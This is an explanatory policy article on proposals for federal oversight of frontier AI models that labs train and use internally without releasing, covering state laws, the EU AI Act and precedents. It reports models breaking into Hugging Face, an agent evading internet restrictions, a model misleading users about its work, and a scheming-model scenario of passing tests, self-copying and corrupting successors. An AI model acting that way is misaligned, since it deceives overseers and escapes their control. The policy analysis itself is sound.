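# Proposals for federal oversight of the AI models that frontier labs build and use but do not release

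## What a lab does with a model before release

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab works on a new model for months before any customer can use it, and for part of that time the lab uses the model for its own work. Some models never reach customers. Several proposals in the United States would give a federal agency, a safety board or licensed private auditors authority over this period of training, testing and internal use.

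Most AI safety rules apply after a model is released. Kwon and Casper (2026) compared American and European frameworks as they stood in January 2026 in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* and found that they focus on systems with outside users, although the EU, California and New York place some duties on internal use.

Internal development covers everything a lab does with a model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it: training, testing, storage and use inside the company. Internal deployment is the part of this in which the lab uses the model for work, such as writing code or running experiments. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the research organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper use nearly the same definition, but they use "development"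 more narrowly than this section does, to mean building tools that are not yet in operation. Release, also called external deployment, means making a model available to anyone outside the company. An exception is when a lab lends a finished model to a government or private tester shortly before launch, which is usually called pre-release review and does not count as release.

### From the training run to the public

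A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. In the main training run, or pre-training, software adjusts the weights over weeks or months so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet follow instructions reliably. During training, the lab saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model that engineers can test, copy or train further in a different direction, and anyone who steals the file can use it too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, lists encryption and tighter access controls for checkpoints among the company's internal safeguards.

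Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's reasoning models learn this way to write out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps, before they answer. The grader can be a program, a person or another AI model. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra was the first OpenAI model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training.

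This stage matters for oversight because many of the training tasks require the model to run code or operate software, so it acts on real computers before it becomes a product. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the precautions the company now takes. Model-written code runs in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems, and network controls separate the riskier work from the internet. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to more elaborate systems for investigation. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

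Tests run alongside the training and after it. Some measure what the model can do. OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy first published in December 2023, and the upper of its two cybersecurity grades is Critical. A model reaches that grade in either of two ways:

- it finds previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and builds working attacks on them, with no human help;
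- it devises and carries out a new kind of cyberattack from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

Labs test for this by having the model attempt it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company gave Astra 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. During the exercise, the model found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built a chain of attacks that broke out of a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

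Labs also test how a model behaves when a rule stands in its way. OpenAI gave Astra some of the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and placed decoy targets nearby, to see whether the model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the simulated runs with its production safeguards off, and Astra never did. The company later added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

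Staff can begin using a model while testing continues. For Astra, OpenAI introduced what it calls blocking alignment evaluations, which a model must pass before internal use, and then a period of restricted use before more employees could use the model as a coding agent. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps, often with nobody watching each step. Agents also do research. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's newsletter review of a later OpenAI system card, quotes the company's list of what a research agent could get wrong or tamper with: evaluation code and results, training data, research software, and the accounts of experiments that it gives to its human colleagues. The list also describes the work such agents do. In the same card, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first *externally released* model to reach the High grade for AI self-improvement. That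 wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier.

Outside access then usually widens in steps. A lab may first admit a small group of testers, then approved organisations, then paying customers and developers who build products on the model. The stages from training to release can overlap. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing one version of Astra for launch while it held back, and then restarted, a large reinforcement learning run for future versions.

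### How the model inside differs from the public one

Two versions of a model can share nearly all their weights and still behave very differently because of their final rounds of training and what each can access. Labs train the public version to refuse harmful requests and use filters to check its inputs and outputs. According to Kwon and Casper, researchers inside the labs often use "helpful-only" versions, designed to comply with any request. Labs accept this because the users are employees rather than anonymous customers, and because a model that refuses requests is less useful for research.

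Access differs even more between internal systems and public chatbots. A customer uses a chatbot through a defined interface that meters and logs each request. According to Kwon and Casper, an internal system may also have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code, and launch training runs. It may also call on other AI systems and direct their work. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite the standing instructions that shape its behaviour, which an outside user normally cannot do. Stix and colleagues similarly distinguish the privileged access that staff and other AI systems have to the model from its privileged application, meaning valuable uses such as automating AI research.

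The internal version also changes more often. Customers want a product that behaves consistently, so a lab names each public version and keeps it fairly stable. The internal version doesn't have to meet that demand, so engineers can retrain it on company data, connect it to new tools or split it into several variants without assigning a version number or announcing the change. Kwon and Casper conclude that it can be hard to tell where one internal system ends and another begins.

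Controls on internal use are not always looser than those on customer use. OpenAI built its monitoring for misaligned behaviour (actions that depart from what the developer intended) for internal use first, and extended it to all tool use by customers only with Astra. But it acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and internal use in which models had tools. It is uncertain how closely OpenAI's practice resembles that of other labs. Stix and colleagues concede that there is a significant information gap about how companies deploy models internally, and much of what is known comes from what companies choose to publish.

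### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, while OpenAI was still training GPT-6 Astra, some of its other models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. After new test results for Astra, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it "cannot rule out" a Critical rating for the model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

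While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI first paused all internal activity involving the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. These steps followed from the company's own policy. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), that policy requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place during development, whatever its release plans, and to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate ones.

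By 18 August some of the training and testing had resumed, but a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access first and promised access to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days. A smaller group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions, and wider access for defenders was to follow through an OpenAI programme called Daybreak Blue.

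OpenAI trained and tested GPT-6.1 Astra but did not release it. The company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, but cancelled the launch in late September. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relayed a New York Times report that the model had failed to meet safety standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal. According to an account of her interview in Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*, the model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks, but it sometimes misled users about what it had done, continued without checking with them, or used outside tools where that could be risky. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*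 adds that internal evaluations found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model.

OpenAI still hopes to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later members of the GPT-6 family, Digital Trends reports, which would mean keeping the base model and training it further. It is unclear from these accounts whether staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra itself. The cancellation was separate from OpenAI's decision the same month to stop training its most powerful models, which came after an agent got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

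OpenAI withheld only the Astra version of GPT-6.1. It released the smaller Sol and Terra models, and it rates Terra, which came out in October, as Critical in cybersecurity too. On 17 November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes this model as the successor to the abandoned update and notes that OpenAI had only recently resumed the paused training, after cutting off the models' internet access. Bloomberg does not report whether GPT-6.2 was built from the shelved model's base.

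### What an overseer might do

OpenAI made each of these decisions itself, under rules that it wrote and can change. An outside overseer could enter the process in four ways.

- **Receive reports.** The lab must send the overseer specified information, such as a test result like the one of 7 August or a summary of how staff are using an unreleased model.
- **Inspect.** The overseer's own people may examine models, records and computer systems on the spot, much as inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal nuclear safety agency, work inside nuclear facilities.
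- **Approve in advance.** The lab may not take a given step, for instance starting a training run or giving staff a new model, until the overseer has agreed; a rule of this kind is called licensing.
- **Order a halt.** The overseer may compel a lab to stop training, using or releasing a model, where today the lab decides for itself whether to pause.

A law can grant one of these powers without the rest. If the overseer does nothing, a lab has to wait under an approval power, such as a licensing rule, but can carry on under a halt power. Any such law also needs a trigger, the fact that brings a model or a company under it. Release is the familiar trigger because it is public and has a date. The dispute is over whether any of the four powers should apply before release.

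## What current rules require for unreleased models

American law gives overseers little more than the right to receive reports about a model that never leaves the company that built it. California already requires reports on internal use, New York will require them from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. None of these rules requires a lab to get approval before it trains a model or gives it to staff.

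The state laws are mild partly because a stricter bill failed. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required the full shutdown of a model that crossed certain risk thresholds. This was among the bill's most controversial provisions, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Legislators left it out of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. The bills that passed mostly turn existing industry practice into law. They require a developer to write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess its models for dangerous capabilities and act on the risks it finds.

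### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. Its public reporting duties depend on release. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model, which under the law means making the model available to a third party. OpenAI would therefore not have had to publish a report on GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved in September 2026, as long as it did not make the model available to a third party.

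Other clauses deal with internal use. They apply to large frontier developers, a group that American bills usually define by the computing power behind a model and by cost or revenue. As Kwon and Casper set out the text, such a developer must:

- describe in its published framework how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the controls on it;
- review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally", a phrase that the law does not define;
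- send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- state in any incident report whether the incident involved internal use.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must be one of the listed kinds, such as a cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, or a loss of control, which means that a model acts outside its developer's authority and the developer cannot reliably stop it. A research agent that corrupts its own lab's experiments would not count as a catastrophic risk unless it also threatened harm on that scale.

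The quarterly summaries contain the company's conclusions but not the test results behind them. State officials may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

Critical safety incidents have a shorter deadline. A developer must report one within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But this duty begins only when something has gone wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI found that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It chose to announce this finding, which was a test result and may not have counted as an incident.

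SB 53 also protects some employees who raise concerns. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on how they are investigating each report. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem may not be covered.

How much officials learn from all this depends on decisions that California is still making. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by a group led by Scott Singer, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it because they hold much of the technical expertise, while government bodies check their claims. More than a year after the law passed, the paper still treats some basic matters as open, including which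 companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. It also predicts that California will need stronger outside evaluators and a response to automated AI research, the use of AI systems to build better ones.

SB 53 provides little checking of internal model use. CSIS reports that legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final version. Developers now have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, but they don't have to use one.

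### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The final text differs from the original bill, which required outside evaluation. The law's clauses on internal use nearly match California's and also leave "extensively" undefined, but the two laws differ in other ways that affect unreleased models.

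| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Already in force | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline where death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Required before a developer builds, releases or runs a frontier model in the state; lasts two years |
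| Protection for staff who raise concerns | For staff responsible for critical safety risks | None in the act |
| Outside audit | Optional, with disclosure | Optional, with disclosure |

For internal models, registration may matter more than the faster deadline. Developers will have to file with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, so the office will have a list of the companies it oversees, including any that have released nothing recently. The list will not include the models each company runs internally. The act also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A lab could argue that a model it trained in Texas, for use by staff in California, falls outside the act.

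Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which has the same basic structure as the other two laws but requires annual outside audits from 2028. If auditors check a developer's compliance with its whole safety framework, they will have to examine internal use wherever the framework covers it, though they would still be applying a framework the developer wrote itself. Michigan's HB 4668 would require similar audits, but it is not close to approval, and CSIS warns that legislators may drop the requirement, as they did in California.

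Congress could override all three laws, which is known as preemption. The Trump administration has asked it for a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act probably covers internal use more broadly than the American laws do, but this coverage depends on a chain of definitions that nobody has yet tested. The Act applies when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(11) defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use". Kwon and Casper, following a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, read this to mean that a lab puts an AI system into service, and the Act's duties begin, when it sets up the system for its own staff in the EU.

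A lab might claim a research exemption for its internal work. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development only until a company markets a system or puts it into service, so the exemption ends once the system is in practical use. Article 2(6) has no such time limit, but it covers only systems that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model built to study how AI systems go wrong would qualify. Kwon and Casper argue that a coding agent helping to build the next commercial model should not, because its work serves a product.

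The Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, roughly the trained weights, from an AI system, the working tool that a company builds around it. The provision that brings general-purpose models under the Act mentions only placing them on the market, which would seem to exclude a purely internal model. But under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Most internal models need tools and permissions before they can do useful work, so most would come under the Act this way.

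Labs can meet their duties for the most capable models by signing the Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Signatories must assess and reduce serious risks along "the entire model lifecycle", including the period before release, and must report serious incidents even if they never release the model. The Code requires a detailed Model Report, with test results and descriptions of capabilities, only when a lab places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that when a lab uses a model only internally, European regulators mainly receive the lab's general safety framework.

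That conclusion fits poorly with Recital 97. If building a model into an internal tool counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report would seem to be due too. Until regulators or a court settle this, labs have good reason to prefer the reading that requires less of them. It is also doubtful whether any of these duties apply to an American lab whose staff use a model only in the United States.

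### Federal arrangements

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software flaws in major operating systems. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to design a voluntary testing framework within 60 days. A classified benchmark would measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and the NSA's director would use the result to decide whether the model was a "covered frontier model". Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that the developer of a covered model would then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft of the order reportedly set this period at 90 days.

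It is unclear how much the order affects a model that a lab does not intend to share. The order's text, as quoted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), invites developers to work with the government on whether models "under development" meet the definition, so officials could learn of a model while the lab is still training it. But the 30-day period ends when outsiders get access, which never happens with a purely internal model. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at automating AI research but mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold.

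The order expressly states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that this disclaimer covers the development of models as well as their distribution. The disclaimer limits what officials can do under the order, but Congress could still require licences by statute.

The framework was due in early August, but the White House decided to keep it secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear which models the framework covers. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review. A published threshold for computing power makes that possible, because a lab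 knows roughly how much it will use. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), while SB 1047 used 10²⁶. De Mooy does not think a threshold is enough by itself, since later training can change what a model can do while using little computing power. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, so legislators may not learn how the reviews are going either.

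Labs may feel pressure to cooperate even when cooperation is voluntary. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. De Mooy describes a 19-day shutdown of the company's frontier models under that order, followed by a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both episodes mainly concerned access by people outside the labs, so they are weak evidence about models that a lab does not release. However, a ban based on citizenship could also affect a lab's own foreign employees.

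The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI, has had more direct contact with unreleased models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and then CAISI until 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to it since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to do the same. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were never released to the public, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. Developers often submit versions with reduced safeguards, which are closer to the helpful-only models that researchers use inside the labs. But a lab can withdraw from its agreement at any time, and the centre cannot demand a model or delay its release. Officials also cannot learn from testing a model what the lab is using it for.

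On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a document that covers more of what happens inside a lab. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* gives its full title as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which some commentators shorten to the White House accord and others to the Joint Commitment. The article describes four layers of control: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

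The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the commitment to monitor capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", and to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord therefore covers training whether or not the model is later released. It also covers internal use if "deployment" includes giving a model to the company's own staff, which the accord does not specify. The broader reading better fits the promise about hacking, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that July during a test, not while serving customers.

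The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also lets the companies choose their auditor and sets no common testing method. The signatories plan to develop standards among themselves. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes this route to self-regulation as a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

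### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper found three weaknesses in the frameworks they compared in January 2026: unclear scope, one-time checks on systems that keep changing, and regulators who cannot see what labs have built. Later rules have reduced some of these weaknesses.

The scope of the word "extensively" in SB 53 is unclear. Suppose a lab gives a new model to ten researchers for a month, then connects it to the company's code, and later depends on it for daily work. The law does not specify whether use becomes extensive because of the number of users, the length of time, the connections to other systems or the company's reliance on the results. The lab is the first to judge whether its use is extensive, and officials may never learn that the question arose. The problem is plainer in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the US Senate, whose 2025 text provides for enforcement only when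 a developer releases a system.

One remedy Kwon and Casper consider is to base duties on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. They acknowledge that regulators could not easily verify this. A limit on the total computing power a lab uses to run a model would be easier to check, but it could catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

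SB 53 also shows how occasional checks can miss gradual changes. Each developer decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures" and must explain in its framework how it makes that decision. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a lab assesses in January and then changes every day in February, with more training, new tools and new workflows. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to report. The next quarterly summary would describe a system that is still changing. The EU's Code suits internal use better because it ties reassessment to events such as access to new tools, but it also lets the provider decide whether a change is material.

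Illinois's annual audits will be even less frequent than California's summaries. The September accord suggests a possible solution, since auditors can examine a company's continuous monitoring while the model is still changing. So far, companies have only promised to allow such examinations.

The last gap, and the hardest to close, is in what regulators can see. SB 53 requires "summaries" of risk assessments, so an official who doubts one has no test data to check it against. Users, independent researchers and rival companies all produce evidence about a public model, but not about an internal one. Even a regulator with the power to demand code and weights has to know whom to ask and what to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need facts about a model's computing power, capabilities and uses to show that a law applies, but often cannot compel a company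 to supply those facts until they have shown that it does.

New York's register will solve part of this problem by requiring developers to identify themselves. The bigger change since January is in outside checking. Kwon and Casper found that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides an independent way to verify what developers report, and that is still true. But Illinois has now made outside audits compulsory from 2028, and three more labs have opened their models to CAISSI, though it sees only the models that a lab decides to send.

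## The case for a regulator that can inspect and halt internal development

Some legislators, campaigners and researchers want a federal regulator that could inspect an unreleased model without the lab's consent and order the lab to stop work on it. The argument for such a regulator has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can cause serious harm while only its developer is using it.
2. The developer gains by running that risk, and its secrecy prevents outsiders from correcting it.
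3. If legal duties begin at release, a developer can avoid them by keeping its strongest models inside the company.
4. So a public authority should be able to inspect models before release and, where necessary, halt work on them.

The premises support giving a regulator some authority before release, but that might be only a right to receive reports. To justify a power to halt development, supporters must also argue that a lab might discover a serious danger and carry on anyway, or miss one that an inspector would notice. They must also believe that the regulator would judge better than the lab often enough to be worth the interference.

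### Dangers that need no release

Writing in 2025, Stix and colleagues describe two ways an unreleased model could do great damage. Both involve systems much more capable than those of that year, and both start with a lab handing its AI research over to AI.

In one scenario, the lab unknowingly relies on a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model behaves well enough to pass its tests, so the lab lets it write research code or even replace some safety researchers. This work gives the model access to computing power and other resources, which it can use for its own ends without anyone noticing. According to *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a report from the think tank IAPS, the model might then run unauthorised copies of itself on company servers, leak its own code, or corrupt the development of later models. Corrupted successors could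 be especially hard to fix, because the lab may already have used one of them to build the next.

An inspector might not catch such a model. The scenario assumes that the model deceives its own developers, so it could also deceive an inspector who runs the same tests. A regulator could do more by requiring precautions that work even when nobody has detected a problem, such as limiting a research agent's permissions or having people check the training data for the next model. These precautions slow research, which gives a lab racing its competitors a reason to skip them.

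In the other scenario, the model may do exactly as its developers ask. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers a lab has. A lab that automates their work can improve its models faster, and the better models speed up the research further. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could pull far ahead before anybody outside knew, and gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, a web summary of the same work, adds that some companies may give only a few teams or executives access to the models.

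A regulator would deal with only part of this danger. Inspection would end the secrecy, but the power to halt development would shift some control from the company to the government, which could also misuse a powerful model. Stix and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that many of their concerns would remain if the state took over a lab.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, has a separate concern about how people use these models. Its *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. A rule about uses could apply to a model that is neither scheming nor far ahead of its rivals. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came from such a use. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately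 left safeguards off during a test, and that one of the two models involved was an unreleased prototype.

Both Apollo scenarios start from research that has already begun. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's AI testing body. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, the institute told him that companies now use AI to build their next models, that this trend seems to be accelerating, and that how far it will go is highly uncertain.

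### Why supporters do not rely on the labs

A lab has strong commercial reasons to start using a new model quickly. If automated research helps the leading company extend its lead, as Stix and colleagues expect, a lab that spends two extra months on checks could lose its competitive position as well as two months of progress. The company would keep most of the gains from going ahead, but other people would bear much of the harm if something went wrong.

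Outsiders cannot easily correct a lab's mistakes with an unreleased model because they cannot use it. Employees can use it, but they may have reasons to stay quiet. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry in October 2026 by questioning former OpenAI and Anthropic staff who had left over safety concerns (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, former employees described commercial pressures, contract terms and financial penalties that can discourage staff from raising concerns. The committee also found that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

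The labs reply that they hold back when they find a problem. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI policy executive, told the committee that cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra's release was "evidence that OpenAI takes safety really seriously", according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. OpenAI's policy is to safeguard models during development if they are Critical or if it expects them to reach that grade, according to a survey answer in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025).

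Anthropic's example is stronger because it concerns development itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. A lab will evidently give up some time for safety, but it is less clear that it would do so if it risked losing the lead.

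### The incentive to withhold release

Stix and colleagues expect labs to become more secretive as their models improve. They argue that companies may release fewer models to gain a competitive advantage, and may never release some of the most capable systems.

A simple calculation shows how a rule that begins at release could strengthen this tendency. Let R be what a lab would earn by releasing a model, K the cost of letting rivals study it, and C the cost of complying with rules that apply only on release. The lab gains from releasing the model if

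R > K + C

The calculation leaves out the value of using the model internally, because the lab gets that value whether or not it releases the model. A stricter release rule raises C, which makes release less attractive, but it does not limit internal use. In a borderline case, the lab would keep the model to itself, and outsiders would lose the chance to examine it. If the same duties applied to internal use, the lab could not avoid C by withholding the model, so C would no longer affect whether it releases the model.

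How much this matters depends on C. Labs earn money by selling access to their models, so R is usually large, and writing a transparency report costs little by comparison. A review that could delay a launch for months would give a lab a much stronger reason to keep a model internal. By this reasoning, the worst arrangement is a strict review at release with no earlier duties.

The known cases do not yet support the prediction. OpenAI cited test results, not a legal duty, as its reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, but ordinary testing could explain that gap. The argument is a forecast of what labs will do once release rules become stricter and internal use becomes more valuable.

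### Precedents in medicine, nuclear power and biology

American regulators already control some dangerous work that may never lead to a sale. Stix and colleagues reviewed seven fields: dangerous biological agents, new chemicals, new pesticides, reactor research, experimental aircraft, new drugs and new medical devices. They judged the first three to be most like AI, because harm from them can spread quickly and widely and be hard to reverse.

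Drug trials are a familiar example of approval in stages. Before a company tests a new drug on people, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The agency can later stop the trial with an order called a clinical hold, even if no patient has died. The FDA's authority does not depend on a sale, and many of the drugs in these trials never reach the market.

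AI regulation can usefully borrow the FDA's principle that a company should produce evidence before it exposes more people to a risk. But chemists can invent a compound and test it on cells without asking the FDA, whose approval role begins when the drug is about to be given to people. A drug trial is therefore more like a limited release to outside testers than like training or internal use. The drug also remains the same molecule throughout the trial, whereas a lab can retrain an internal model between tests.

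Nuclear power is a better precedent for continuous inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, including small research reactors that sell no electricity, and stations resident inspectors at working power plants. These inspectors can move around a plant much as its employees do. The NRC can also order a shutdown before an accident happens. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty.

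An inspector based inside an AI lab, like one at a nuclear reactor, could notice careless habits that no test of the finished model would reveal. Deciding what counts as unsafe would be harder at the lab, because a reactor's licence sets limits on things such as temperature and pressure using well-understood physics, while nobody has agreed on similar limits for an AI model's behaviour. A thief with access to a model's weights can also copy them, whereas a reactor stays in one place.

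Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens are the closest parallel to AI labs with unreleased models, because the main concern in both is containment. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register with the government before holding any listed pathogen or toxin. Its staff need security clearance, inspectors can arrive without warning, and certain experiments need separate approval. In 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted work on these pathogens at an Army laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, partly because the laboratory could not reliably decontaminate its wastewater, although the Army reported no leak outside the laboratory.

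This programme depends on a list. Officials can name the anthrax bacterium and test a sample for it, but a model's dangerous abilities may emerge during training and surprise even its developer. Halting a model could also be more disruptive than closing a pathogen laboratory if most of the company's engineers rely on it for their daily work.

The rules for new chemicals are a weaker precedent for early regulation. A company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency before it manufactures a new chemical, but the law exempts small quantities made only for research. An AI lab could reasonably ask for a similar exemption, and legislators would then have to decide how much internal use counts as small.

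Stix and colleagues themselves do not recommend a halt power. They want each company to set up its own board and team to oversee internal deployment, and to share a safety document with selected government agencies before staff start using a highly capable model. They say they addressed companies because of the paper's limited scope, and that this choice does not reflect a view on where governments should intervene.

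### Licensing in 2023 and SB 1047

The idea of licensing AI developers came partly from the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published an outline for legislation proposing that developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models register with an independent oversight body with the power to license and audit them. Congress did not enact either proposal.

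California's SB 1047 came closer to becoming law. The version the legislature passed in 2024 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol, and meet the shutdown requirement.

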